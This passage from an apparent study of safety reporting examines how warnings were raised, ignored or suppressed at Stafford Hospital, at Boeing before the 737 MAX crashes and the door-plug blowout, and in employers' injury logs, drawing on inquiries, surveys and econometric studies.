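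The trust, the National Health Service (NHS) body that ran the hospital, also needed to balance its books. It wanted to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence, and had to convince the regulator, Monitor, that its finances were sound. The board approved staff cuts without properly assessing the risk to patients. A later review found that the trust was funding about 901 full-time nursing posts and needed about 120 more. The board discussed the review in a private session in March 2008 and paid for only part of the shortfall. The trust did not reach the recommended level until about the start of 2011. Francis had little doubt that the board had moved slowly because it put the foundation trust application first.

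He also found that people throughout the system gave more weight to good news than to bad. In a 2006 survey, 47% of the trust's staff who responded did not want to be treated in their own hospital, and the trust appears to have reacted by commissioning its own survey. Toni Brisby, who chaired the board, did not review individual complaints because she thought they gave a biased picture. A senior doctor took comfort from an outside report that had supposedly found no problem with the hospital's death rate, but the inquiry established that the report had never existed.

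### Warnings that met with threats

Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, first filled in incident forms, but nobody responded. In October 2007 she formally complained that senior nurses had told her to falsify waiting times. She admitted to the inquiry that she had done so when a patient had already been treated and the wait was only five or ten minutes over the limit. She refused when patients were still unseen 20 or 30 minutes after the limit.

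At first the trust took Donnelly's complaint seriously. It moved two senior nurses out of the department and brought in an outside investigator. Three other complainants gave interviews, and the themes supported her account, though some of the evidence was disputed. But the invitations to interview were left in staff pigeonholes where everyone could see them. Colleagues warned Donnelly to watch her back, and one locked her in a toilet and demanded to know whether Donnelly was going to report her too. A relative had to collect Donnelly after late shifts because she was afraid to walk to her car.

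Donnelly turned to her union, the Royal College of Nursing. By her account, its regional officer told her to keep her head down. She did not know that he was also representing the nurses she had accused. He disputed her version, but Francis accepted that she had approached him and received no further help. The two nurses reportedly got low-level warnings under an agreement between the union officer and the chief executive, Martin Yeates. The investigation then stopped, the nurses returned to the department, and the trust never formally decided whether Donnelly had been right. The trust told no outside body about the case, not even the Healthcare Commission while it was investigating the same department. Donnelly left in June 2008.

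Nobody acted on Donnelly's incident forms. When she made a formal complaint, fellow nurses threatened her, and the complaint went no further than the chief executive. A promise of immunity from the trust would not have protected her from those nurses. Better confidentiality might have helped the other witnesses, but probably not Donnelly, because her colleagues knew she had complained.

Pradip Singh, a consultant gastroenterologist, wrote repeatedly to managers about risks to patients, including the lack of nurses on ward rounds. In March 2009 the trust suspended him over his behavior toward nursing staff during an argument about one of those rounds. A new medical director reinstated him with an apology. Singh believed the trust had victimized him for speaking up, but Francis could not confirm an ulterior motive.

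### Warnings that nobody acted on

The reports about staffing were often vivid. One nurse described being the only trained nurse on a ward with 11 patients to wash in bed, four blood transfusions and a chemotherapy treatment. When Helen Moss arrived as director of nursing in December 2006, about eight months of incidents and complaints had not been entered on the system. The board later received lists of "top themes", which hid how steadily the staffing reports were coming in. Staff who wrote the reports often heard nothing back.

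Gillian Astbury's death shows that a report could reach the regional health authority without anyone acting on it. Astbury, who was diabetic, died on 11 April 2007 after nurses failed to give her insulin. Within days the trust filed a report on a national system, and the authority flagged it as serious. The authority's director of nursing received an email with a link to the report but did not open it, and nobody seems to have expected him to. The trust's solicitor, Stuart Knowles, investigated and warned that similar failures were happening regularly. It is unclear what the trust did with his findings. The authority closed the case in March 2010, six months before it received a copy of his findings.

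Senior doctors who raised concerns had little more success. Dr. Daggett, a consultant physician, wrote to managers from 2001 to 2008 about shortages of doctors and nurses and the care of emergency patients. Most of the managers replied courteously and defended the trust. He told the inquiry that consultants who complained were told to "get back in their box".

Turner, the trainee, had more success because he kept trying new people. His educational supervisor and two senior doctors in the department could not or did not change anything. He phoned the Healthcare Commission twice without a response and got through on the third attempt. He also described the department's dangers in a training survey in June 2008. The region's acting postgraduate dean raised this with the trust but did not tell the national training board, because she wrongly thought the commission's investigation made the matter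 confidential. When Turner challenged Yeates at a staff meeting that year, Yeates seemed angry at first, but then hired another consultant and promoted Turner. By then the commission had written to Yeates about the department, so it is hard to know how much Turner's challenge achieved by itself.

In one case, trust staff withheld a senior doctor's warning from the coroner. John Moore-Robinson went to the emergency department after a mountain bike accident in April 2006. A junior doctor sent him home with painkillers, and he died the next day of a ruptured spleen. The department's senior consultant, Ivan Phair, wrote a report for the coroner saying that better assessment might have saved him. The trust's head of legal services asked Phair to remove this conclusion, partly to spare the family and partly to avoid bad publicity. Phair cut most of it, but neither the head of legal services nor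 Knowles, who took over the file, sent the coroner any version. The family learned of the report only during the first inquiry. The coroner later doubted that the report would have changed his conclusions, but said it would have helped him write a more focused letter to the trust about preventing similar deaths.

### Warnings that nobody made

Other staff kept quiet or did not pursue their concerns. Mr. David, a consultant surgeon, objected internally to a reorganization of the surgical wards, and managers said things would improve once the trust had foundation status. He never went to an outside body. He told the inquiry that he was near retirement and that there had been "veiled threats" that making trouble could cost him merit awards. "I took the path of least resistance," he said. When other surgeons complained about a colleague, the deputy medical director asked them to put their concerns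 in writing, but they never did.

Neither Daggett nor Singh took his concerns outside the trust before the Healthcare Commission began its investigation. Daggett said he had not understood what the various regulators did. Singh said he had feared for his career, and that he was "not Nelson Mandela". He approached the commission five months into the investigation.

This silence mattered because the regulators knew so little. Monitor granted foundation status from 1 February 2008, without knowing that the Healthcare Commission had written to the trust four days earlier about its high death rates. Monitor's chairman said he would have stopped the process if he had seen the letter. A call from a consultant in 2007 might also have stopped it.

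### Fear and futility

Fear kept some staff at Stafford quiet, but it doesn't explain why the shortage of nurses lasted so long. The trust already had Daggett's letters, a staffing report nearly every day and, by early 2008, its own review. Staffing reports from the frightened nurses would have given the board more of the information it was already failing to use.

Fear probably had more effect on what people reported. A nurse who writes that she was alone on a ward isn't admitting a mistake or accusing a colleague, so the report carries little risk for her. It may even protect her if a patient later comes to harm. Donnelly took a much greater risk by accusing named colleagues of falsifying waiting times. Managers and regulators could not have detected such falsification from the waiting-time figures themselves.

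Donnelly said she had at first kept silent because she was afraid and because the lack of response to her incident forms had convinced her that nobody wanted to know. These reasons reinforced each other. Colleagues who saw the accused nurses return learned that a complaint could bring threats and still achieve nothing, and some told her that this had put them off raising concerns.

Most of this evidence comes from people explaining their own conduct after a scandal. A doctor who did too little has a reason to say that he was afraid or that managers ignored him. But the incident forms, Daggett's letters and the health authority's computer records were made at the time, and are strong evidence that warnings were received but not acted on. They also complicate the idea that more reports are a healthy sign. Moss told the inquiry that increased reporting had been one of the things "going in the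 right direction".

### The disputed number of deaths

News reports often said that poor care at Stafford had killed between 400 and 1,200 people. The range came from a draft of the Healthcare Commission's report, and the commission left it out of the published version. Even the fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote, on the day of the second Francis report, that the failings had "resulted in up to 1200 deaths" (*First, do no harm*, 2013).

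The estimate came from comparing the number of patients who died with the number a statistical model expected to die:

mortality ratio = 100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

The expected number of deaths depends on patients' ages, diagnoses and other illnesses, as hospital staff have coded them. Suppose 1,000 patients die and the expected number is 800. The ratio is 125 and there are 200 excess deaths. Now suppose the hospital had failed to code many serious illnesses, and coding them would raise the expected number to 950. The same 1,000 deaths would then give a ratio of about 105 and only 50 excess deaths.

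The trust blamed its high mortality ratio on coding, and its coding was poor. In a sample from 2007, auditors found errors in 28% of main diagnoses and 40% of secondary ones. But the trust used this explanation to avoid asking whether its care was bad. A regional health official wrote in January 2008 that coding alone could not explain the high rates at the region's trusts.

Excess deaths are the difference between a hospital's actual deaths and the number a statistical model predicts. Even with perfect coding, this figure does not show how many patients better care would have saved, and a hospital with an average mortality ratio can still have avoidable deaths. Francis therefore concluded in 2010 that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the statistics. There is better evidence of serious failure, including an independent review of patients' records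 that found substandard care in a large majority of the cases it examined.

### Candour, guardians and a new incident framework

One of Francis's 290 recommendations in 2013 was that staff who report an incident should be told what was done about it, or why nothing was. Healthwatch's *Our response to the Francis report* (2013) notes that he also recommended a statutory duty of candour. Since November 2014, NHS hospitals in England have had to tell patients or their families when an incident has caused significant harm, and to apologize. Doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be open. The statutory duty addresses cases like that of Moore-Robinson, whose parents did not know what the hospital's own consultant thought. It would have done little to help Donnelly or Daggett, because it doesn't require managers to act on what staff tell them.

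In 2015 Francis published another review, *Freedom to Speak Up*, which led to a network of guardians in NHS organizations. Workers can take a concern to a guardian instead of their line manager. A National Guardian's Office trained and supported the guardians. Donnelly could have turned to a guardian, who would not also have been representing the people she had accused. The guardian would still have needed the chief executive to act.

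The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England published in 2022, replaced the older rules for serious incidents. Trusts no longer have to investigate every serious incident in the same way. They decide where they would learn most from an investigation, and they are supposed to involve staff and families without looking for someone to blame. This is a sensible response to a system in which officials could close Astbury's case without reading the investigation. But it relies more on each trust's judgment, and a board that prefers good news could misuse that freedom.

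Staff surveys suggest that futility remains a problem. The 2024 figures below come from the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), and those for 2025 from the charity Patient Safety Learning:

| Staff in England who agreed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| They would feel safe raising concerns about unsafe care | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Their organization would address such concerns | 56.8% | 55.5% |
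| They feel safe speaking up about anything that concerns them | 61.8% | 60.3% |

The figures changed little in one year, but the gap between the first two rows is substantial. In 2025, at least about one respondent in six felt safe raising a concern about unsafe care but was not confident that anyone would address it. Patient Safety Learning also reports a recent allegation by a clinical manager in Essex, who told a public inquiry he had been told that 4,000 unresolved safety reports needed to be "gone". The trust replied that it takes all reports seriously and investigates them.

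In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the National Guardian's Office's work to NHS England and local organizations. The government agreed to close the office on 30 June 2026. The guardians remain, and the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS* (2025) confirms that the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them. Under NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England takes over training, national data and support for guardians. The office's reviews of how particular organizations treat people who speak up will end, as will the public register of guardians. National data collection from family doctors' practices and private providers will pause for a year.

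Experts quoted by the Health Service Journal (2026) warned that the change would have a "chilling effect" on staff. Some respondents to NHS England's consultation feared that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from a regulator. American pilots distrusted the FAA's own reporting program in 1975 for a similar reason. NHS England promises to keep its confidential support for guardians separate from the staff who handle whistleblowing cases. The Care Quality Commission, which now inspects hospitals, will check each trust's arrangements when it assesses the trust's leadership.

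## Internal warnings before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Like the staff at Stafford, several people at Boeing put safety concerns in writing, to no effect. Some had questioned the software that later contributed to the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

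MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved a control surface on the tail to push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not the power cutoff that had saved the aircraft, so the next day's crew did not know about it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian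 Airlines MAX and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll to 346.

Most of the evidence about the warnings comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. Anyone who searches that many pages after a disaster will find some worries that looked minor at the time, so it matters how people responded to each one.

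### Engineers' questions about MCAS

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a flight simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. An engineer emailed two test pilots about the hazard that month, and from 2015 to 2018 the result appeared in at least six internal documents on MCAS. Boeing did not require simulator training in response. It later found no record of giving the FAA any of these documents, and said the rules did not require it to.

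In December 2015, an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who checked designs on the FAA's behalf, asked in an internal email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing nevertheless delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on a single sensor.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail control at low speed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

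After a test flight in June 2016, in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an authorized representative again raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," except for the possibility that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the controls badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

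These engineers asked the right questions but got wrong or inadequate answers. Their emails went to colleagues who thought pilots would cope, and the representative who raised the concerns in 2016 did not take them to the FAA. Encouraging more people to speak up would not have been enough, because someone also needed to check the assumption about pilots against the simulator result Boeing already had.

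### Ewbank and the rejected safety feature

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a feature already on the company's 787. It estimates the aircraft's speed from other data, such as satellite positioning, so pilots have a second figure if the normal instruments fail. It can also help reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

Boeing staff had discussed the idea before. In February 2013 an employee wrote to a technical pilot on the 737 program that it would be hard to install. The pilot replied that making it standard would probably jeopardize the goal of avoiding simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. In March 2014 an internal document recommended adding it at the next suitable software update, as one of eight changes meant to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft.

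In an internal complaint in 2019, after the crashes, Ewbank wrote that managers had rejected the feature three times because of cost and training. He said Teal had made the final decision. In a letter to a Senate committee in June 2020, Ewbank recalled a manager telling him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX program, said he knew nothing of the proposal until newspapers reported it. He added that Boeing had a detailed process for considering changes and sometimes rejected them because of schedule, cost or lack of need.

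The emails from 2013 support Ewbank's claim about training, but his account of the manager's remark relies on his memory five years later. It is also uncertain whether the feature would have saved anyone. The committee thought it could have given the Lion Air crew another clue, but the Ethiopian crew correctly diagnosed the problem and still crashed.

### Pierson's messages about the factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018 Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and 38 unfinished planes stood outside waiting for parts and work. Pierson warned that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures, whether deliberately or not. He recommended stopping the line until they had caught up. His main messages, and the responses to them, were as follows:

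| Date | Recipient | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2018 | Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 program | The next morning Campbell agreed that quality came before schedule and that staff needed rest |
| 18 July 2018 | Campbell, at a meeting | By Pierson's account, "The military is not a profit-making organization" |
| 19 July 2018 | Campbell | He said he was already taking action but listed no specific measures |
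| 19 December 2018 | Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | A company lawyer contacted Pierson on 7 January |
| 19 February 2019 | Board of directors | No reply |
| 12 March 2019 | Board of directors | No reply |

The remark about the military came after Pierson told Campbell that a military operation would stop over such problems. Pierson had to write again to get that meeting, which took place more than five weeks after his first email. He retired early in August 2018 because he thought management was not taking the problems seriously enough. After the Lion Air crash, he sent messages asking Boeing to tell the accident investigators about conditions at the factory.

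Muilenburg testified in October 2019 that Boeing had looked into the concerns, added quality checks and reported back to Pierson. Pierson denied hearing back. Muilenburg also confirmed that Boeing had not reduced production in response. Boeing cut the production rate only in April 2019, after the second crash, and halted the line in January 2020 because it had about 400 aircraft it could not deliver.

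A Seattle Times report cited by the committee supports Pierson's description of the factory. It put the plant about 26,600 tasks behind schedule at the end of August 2018 and about 31,000 behind a week later. But the committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash, and Pierson had not known about the flaws in MCAS. Stopping the line might have prevented manufacturing defects, but it would not have changed the MCAS software.

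### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of the work of checking new aircraft to manufacturers' employees. It used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to the agency. In 2009 it authorized Boeing to select and manage them under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's authorized representatives therefore judged designs for the FAA while Boeing managers controlled their pay and careers.

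At least four of these representatives knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another knew in 2017 that a cockpit alert was not working on most of the MAX fleet and agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Staying silent did not always break FAA rules, so some representatives may have thought they had no duty to speak.

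In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the staff in its ODA unit, and more than 520 took part. Among the representatives who responded, 39% had felt undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had felt it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure. Respondents also mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the conflict between their two roles.

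Bloomberg notes that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners and was not specifically about the MAX. It measured perceived pressure, so it cannot show how often managers acted improperly. More than 80% were confident that they could address concerns about pressure, according to Business Insider, and Muilenburg told Congress that 97% understood how to report it. But a reporting procedure can be unsafe to use even when employees understand it, and those who are confident they can address a concern may still worry about the consequences.

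Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained its managers how to treat the representatives. Boeing later centralized its investigations of undue pressure, and the FAA proposed fining it $1.25 million over the alleged pressure, according to Focus Malaysia's *FAA employees survey*. Yet 35% of the Boeing employees the FAA interviewed between May and July 2021 still raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, as Aviacionaldia (2021) reported. The difference between 39% and 35% does not show improvement, because the two surveys asked about different things.

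### Fear, production pressure and concealment

Punishment explains less of this history than one might expect. Pierson chose to retire. Colleagues disagreed with the engineers who questioned MCAS, but the committee's account of the engineers' emails mentions no threats. Ewbank wrote in his complaint that fear of retaliation was high, but he had argued for his safety feature before the crashes and managers had turned it down. Fear could still have kept others quiet, and the survey suggests it was common among the representatives.

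Schedule and cost had a more direct effect. Managers kept a countdown clock in the conference room to mark milestones in the MAX's development. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200, so that requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. A manager under this pressure has a reason to reject a safety feature even if he welcomes the engineer's honesty. Giving engineers the immunity that ASRS offers pilots would not remove that reason, because the engineers were challenging the company's decisions rather than admitting their own mistakes.

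Boeing also kept information from the regulator and its customers. In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasizing that it was new might lead to more certification work and training. After discovering the problem with the cockpit alert in August 2017, Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. It gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing blamed its software supplier, but the committee found that Boeing had tested the software in 2015 and missed the fault.

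On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud that October. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, and in March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted him of wire fraud.

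The acquittal settled Forkner's criminal liability, but it did not mean that the FAA had received the information it needed. If his lawyers were right, the engineers who changed MCAS had failed to tell him about the change, even though he dealt with the regulator. A company can mislead a regulator this way even if its representative believes what he says.

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations. They may be right, but that would mean the rules required Boeing to disclose little. Muilenburg told Congress that competitive pressure never took priority over safety, but this is hard to reconcile with the emails about simulator training.

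Speaking up was also a problem at the regulator, the FAA. In a draft 2020 survey of its aviation safety organization, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason why employees did not report them. As in the English health service, more people doubted that speaking up would change anything than cited fear.

### The 2024 expert panel and the door-plug accident

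After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported to the FAA that it had found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers, and that employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). The managers who set pay, promotions and discipline often investigated safety reports too, sometimes about their own part of the company (Skift, *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*). Many employees also did not know how to report a concern.

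Unlike the successful aviation programs Reason described, this arrangement did not separate the people who received reports from those who could punish employees. Boeing had reorganized the ODA unit to make interference harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate when they set salaries or ranked staff for furloughs, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). A low ranking is harder to recognize as punishment than a dismissal, because a manager can give another reason for it. The panel's findings are good evidence that employees feared retaliation, but they do not show how often it happened.

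Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more to do, according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the head of the FAA cut the deadline to 90 days, according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, in the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

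On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a manufacturing error caused another accident. A door plug, which fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant received minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*. Workers at Renton had opened the plug during a repair and had not replaced the four bolts that secured it. Good Morning America reported that investigators could not identify who had left them out.

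Boeing required workers to make a record when they removed such a part, but nobody did so for this door plug. Without the record, nothing prompted inspectors to check the bolts. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for not adequately training, guiding and overseeing its workers (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). This finding does not establish that anyone kept quiet from fear. The workers may not have known that they needed to make a record, in which case a promise of immunity would have had no effect.

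The NTSB also faulted the FAA for not making sure Boeing dealt with repeated defects, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. Boeing said it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen safety and quality. OPB (2025) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many improvements but wanted more. The NTSB's recommendations included another independent review of Boeing's safety culture, according to CBS News.

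Schedule pressure on the staff acting for the FAA also persisted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had judged noncompliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

### More reports through Speak Up

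Boeing employees can report safety and quality concerns through an internal channel called Speak Up. In April 2024, Boeing said that reports since January had risen by more than 500% compared with 2023, and called this progress toward a culture without fear of retaliation. The following month, Boeing's improvement plan for the FAA included better confidentiality for people who used Speak Up and updates on what happened to their reports.

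Problems at the factory are unlikely to have increased sixfold within a few months, especially because the FAA had capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. As with the Danish controllers, most of the increase probably came from a higher reporting rate, although some reports may have been about defects that had gone unreported for years.

Reports could have increased after the door plug blew out even if the chance of being punished had not changed, so the increase does not establish Boeing's claim that employees were less afraid. Employees could see what an unreported defect might do, and managers were urging them to come forward. An employee who still distrusted her manager might report a missing bolt because she now expected someone to act on it.

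To show that trust had improved, Boeing would need to track how people who gave their names in reports fared afterwards in pay and furlough rankings. It would also need to compare the reports with what its own inspectors and the FAA found independently before it could show that defects had fallen. The safety culture review the NTSB recommended could examine both.

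## Injuries missing from employers' records

An injury at work is often recorded outside the employer's files, such as in a claim for medical treatment. Researchers can check employers' figures against these records, as federal auditors did with hospital charts. In the United States, the employer's record is usually a log required by the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA relies on these logs to target its enforcement, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An employer who records every injury may therefore attract more inspectors than one who doesn't.

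### Injury logs and medical claims in construction

Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims for the same companies' workers. They identified the injuries in the claims that belonged in the log and checked how many the contractors had recorded:

underreporting = 1 − (eligible injuries in the log ÷ eligible injuries in the claims)

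They also surveyed workers about their company's safety climate, meaning how much the company seemed to prioritize safety in practice. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% for contractors with a good one.

Suppose two contractors each have 100 injuries that belong in the log. At these rates, the one with the poor climate records 19 and the other records 53. A client who hires based on the logs will pick the first contractor because it looks nearly three times as safe, even though both had the same number of injuries.

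Comparing injury claims with employers' logs misses injuries that workers hid from everyone, because a claim exists only if somebody sought treatment and said the injury happened at work. The logs could therefore be missing more injuries than the comparison finds. The comparison also can't show who kept an injury out of the log. A worker whose injury led to a claim had told someone about it, so many of the omissions may come from the company rather than from frightened workers. Some may result from disagreements about whether an injury was serious enough to record. A contractor that neglects safety may also neglect its paperwork, even if nobody there fears punishment.

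Glazner and colleagues had earlier done a cruder check, using insurance claims at the 433 companies that built Denver's airport. The claims implied an injury rate twice the published rate for construction in the area, but the airport may have been more dangerous than other sites. Probst and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each contractor's log with its own workers' claims.

National injury figures may also miss injuries at small construction firms in particular, according to research described in EHS Today's *National Injury Stats May Underestimate Construction Injuries*. The figures leave out federal workers and the self-employed, who together make up about a quarter of the construction workforce. Changes to OSHA's recording rules in 1995 and 2001 may have contributed to the falling injury figures.

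A survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters by Lipscomb and colleagues, summarized in EHS Today's *Union Carpenters*, provides more direct evidence that workers themselves leave injuries unreported. Fifty-eight percent said their current site had some safety incentive or some negative consequence for getting injured. Reporting was 50% less prevalent where employers disciplined workers for injuries, and over 30% of the carpenters said workers rarely or almost never reported their injuries. Anonymity probably made the answers franker, but the researchers had no independent count of injuries, and apprentices who resented their employers may have exaggerated both the discipline and the underreporting.

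### Drug tests after accidents

An employer can deter reports without punishing anyone for an injury. *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?* (Morantz and Mas, 2008) examines a large American retail chain that already tested job applicants and employees it suspected of using drugs. Between late 2004 and early 2006, the chain introduced post-accident tests in 17 districts. Anyone who reported an injury that needed medical attention had to give a saliva sample in front of a supervisor, whether or not they had caused the accident. The policy allowed lesser penalties, but the company dismissed everyone who tested positive.

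In the inequality for the decision to report, the drug test raised q, the chance of a sanction, for drug users. It also raised X, the harm from exposure, for anyone who disliked the test or feared a false positive. Employees who did not report an injury could already be disciplined, but only if the company found out.

The districts adopted the test at different times, and 27 other districts did not adopt it at all. Morantz and Mas could therefore compare changes in both groups over five years. In simplified form, their model was:

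expected claims = district effect × period effect × hours^β × e^(Γ × test)

"Test" is 1 once a district has introduced testing and 0 before. The district effect absorbs lasting differences between districts, and the period effect absorbs changes that affected all of them. Γ measures what changed when testing began. For workers' compensation claims, which cover medical costs and lost wages, Γ was −0.123, a fall of about 12% (e^−0.123 ≈ 0.88). Reports of minor injuries that needed only first aid fell by 18%.

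This drop is unlikely to be a coincidence. Morantz and Mas assigned made-up starting dates to randomly chosen districts 1,000 times, and fewer than 1% of the trials produced a fall as large as the real one. But the drop could mean that employees used fewer drugs, took more care or hid more injuries. To separate these explanations, Morantz and Mas compared injuries that are hard to hide with injuries that are easier to hide. If employees were simply having fewer accidents, both kinds should fall by similar amounts.

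| Comparison | Harder to hide | Easier to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost-work claims: −6% | First-aid reports: −18% |
| Cuts and other injuries, all compensation claims | Cuts: −7% | Others: −12% |
| Cuts and other injuries, first-aid reports | Cuts: +19% | Others: −27% |
| Sudden and gradual injuries, all compensation claims | Sudden: −13% | Gradual: −35% |

All four comparisons point toward hiding, but they are not equally convincing. The 6% fall in lost-work claims and the difference between cuts and other injuries among compensation claims could both be due to chance. Among claims for medical costs alone, cuts fell slightly more than other injuries. The first-aid reports are the hardest to explain by greater care, because a more careful workforce should not have more cuts. The extra reports of cuts may have come from supervisors who became stricter about recording injuries they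 could see. Company officials said the new test had drawn attention to the old duty to report.

Gradual injuries, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, are the easiest to conceal because employees can blame them on something outside work. The policy formally exempted these injuries from testing, so employees had no official reason to hide them. But officials doubted that employees knew about the exemption, and the company routinely told supervisors, "When in doubt, test."

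Another result counts against hiding. If drug users had mostly hidden the injuries they could hide, a higher share of drug tests should have been positive after cuts they couldn't hide, but the share was not higher. Drug users might also be especially prone to minor injuries, in which case less drug use would reduce minor injuries more than serious ones. Morantz and Mas knew of no evidence for this but could not rule it out, and they called their own evidence of underreporting "circumstantial". Employees probably hid some injuries, but the study can't show how much of the 12% this explains.

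The company had little financial reason to find out whether injuries were being prevented or hidden. Every four weeks, the fall in claims saved it about $93,000 across the 17 districts, while the tests cost about $7,000. In the short run, an employer saves the same compensation in either case. But when an injury is hidden, the employee may pay for treatment or go without it, and the hazard stays in the store.

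### Bonuses for low injury rates

Employers can also discourage injury reports by rewarding workers when there are none. GAO distinguished rate-based programs, which reward workers for low rates of reported injuries, from behavior-based programs, which reward actions such as recommending a safety improvement. In GAO's survey of American manufacturers, summarized in ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), an estimated 22% had rate-based programs and 14% had behavior-based ones. A quarter had a safety incentive program, so a good number must have had both types.

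Suppose each member of a 20-person crew gets $100 if the month passes without a recorded injury. If one of them sprains her wrist and reports it, she loses $100 and her colleagues together lose $1,900. Her colleagues may not welcome the report, even if her manager would. A promise of immunity would not help, because she isn't afraid of being disciplined. A confidential report might hide her name, but the crew would still lose the bonus and could probably guess who was injured.

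The bonus also gives the crew a reason to work more safely, so a fall in recorded injuries after a company introduces one could reflect fewer injuries, less reporting or both. GAO found little research on how incentive programs affect reporting, although several experts saw a link. Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says* describes GAO's conclusion that rewards for low injury rates "may discourage" reporting, as may drug and alcohol tests after accidents. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is mostly expert opinion. A better test would introduce the bonus at some sites and not others, then use Probst and colleagues' method of comparing the logs with medical claims.

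A behavior-based program avoids the most obvious incentive to hide injuries, because nobody loses the reward when one is reported. Staff may file trivial suggestions to earn the reward, but that is less dangerous than hiding injuries.

### Recessions and fatal accidents

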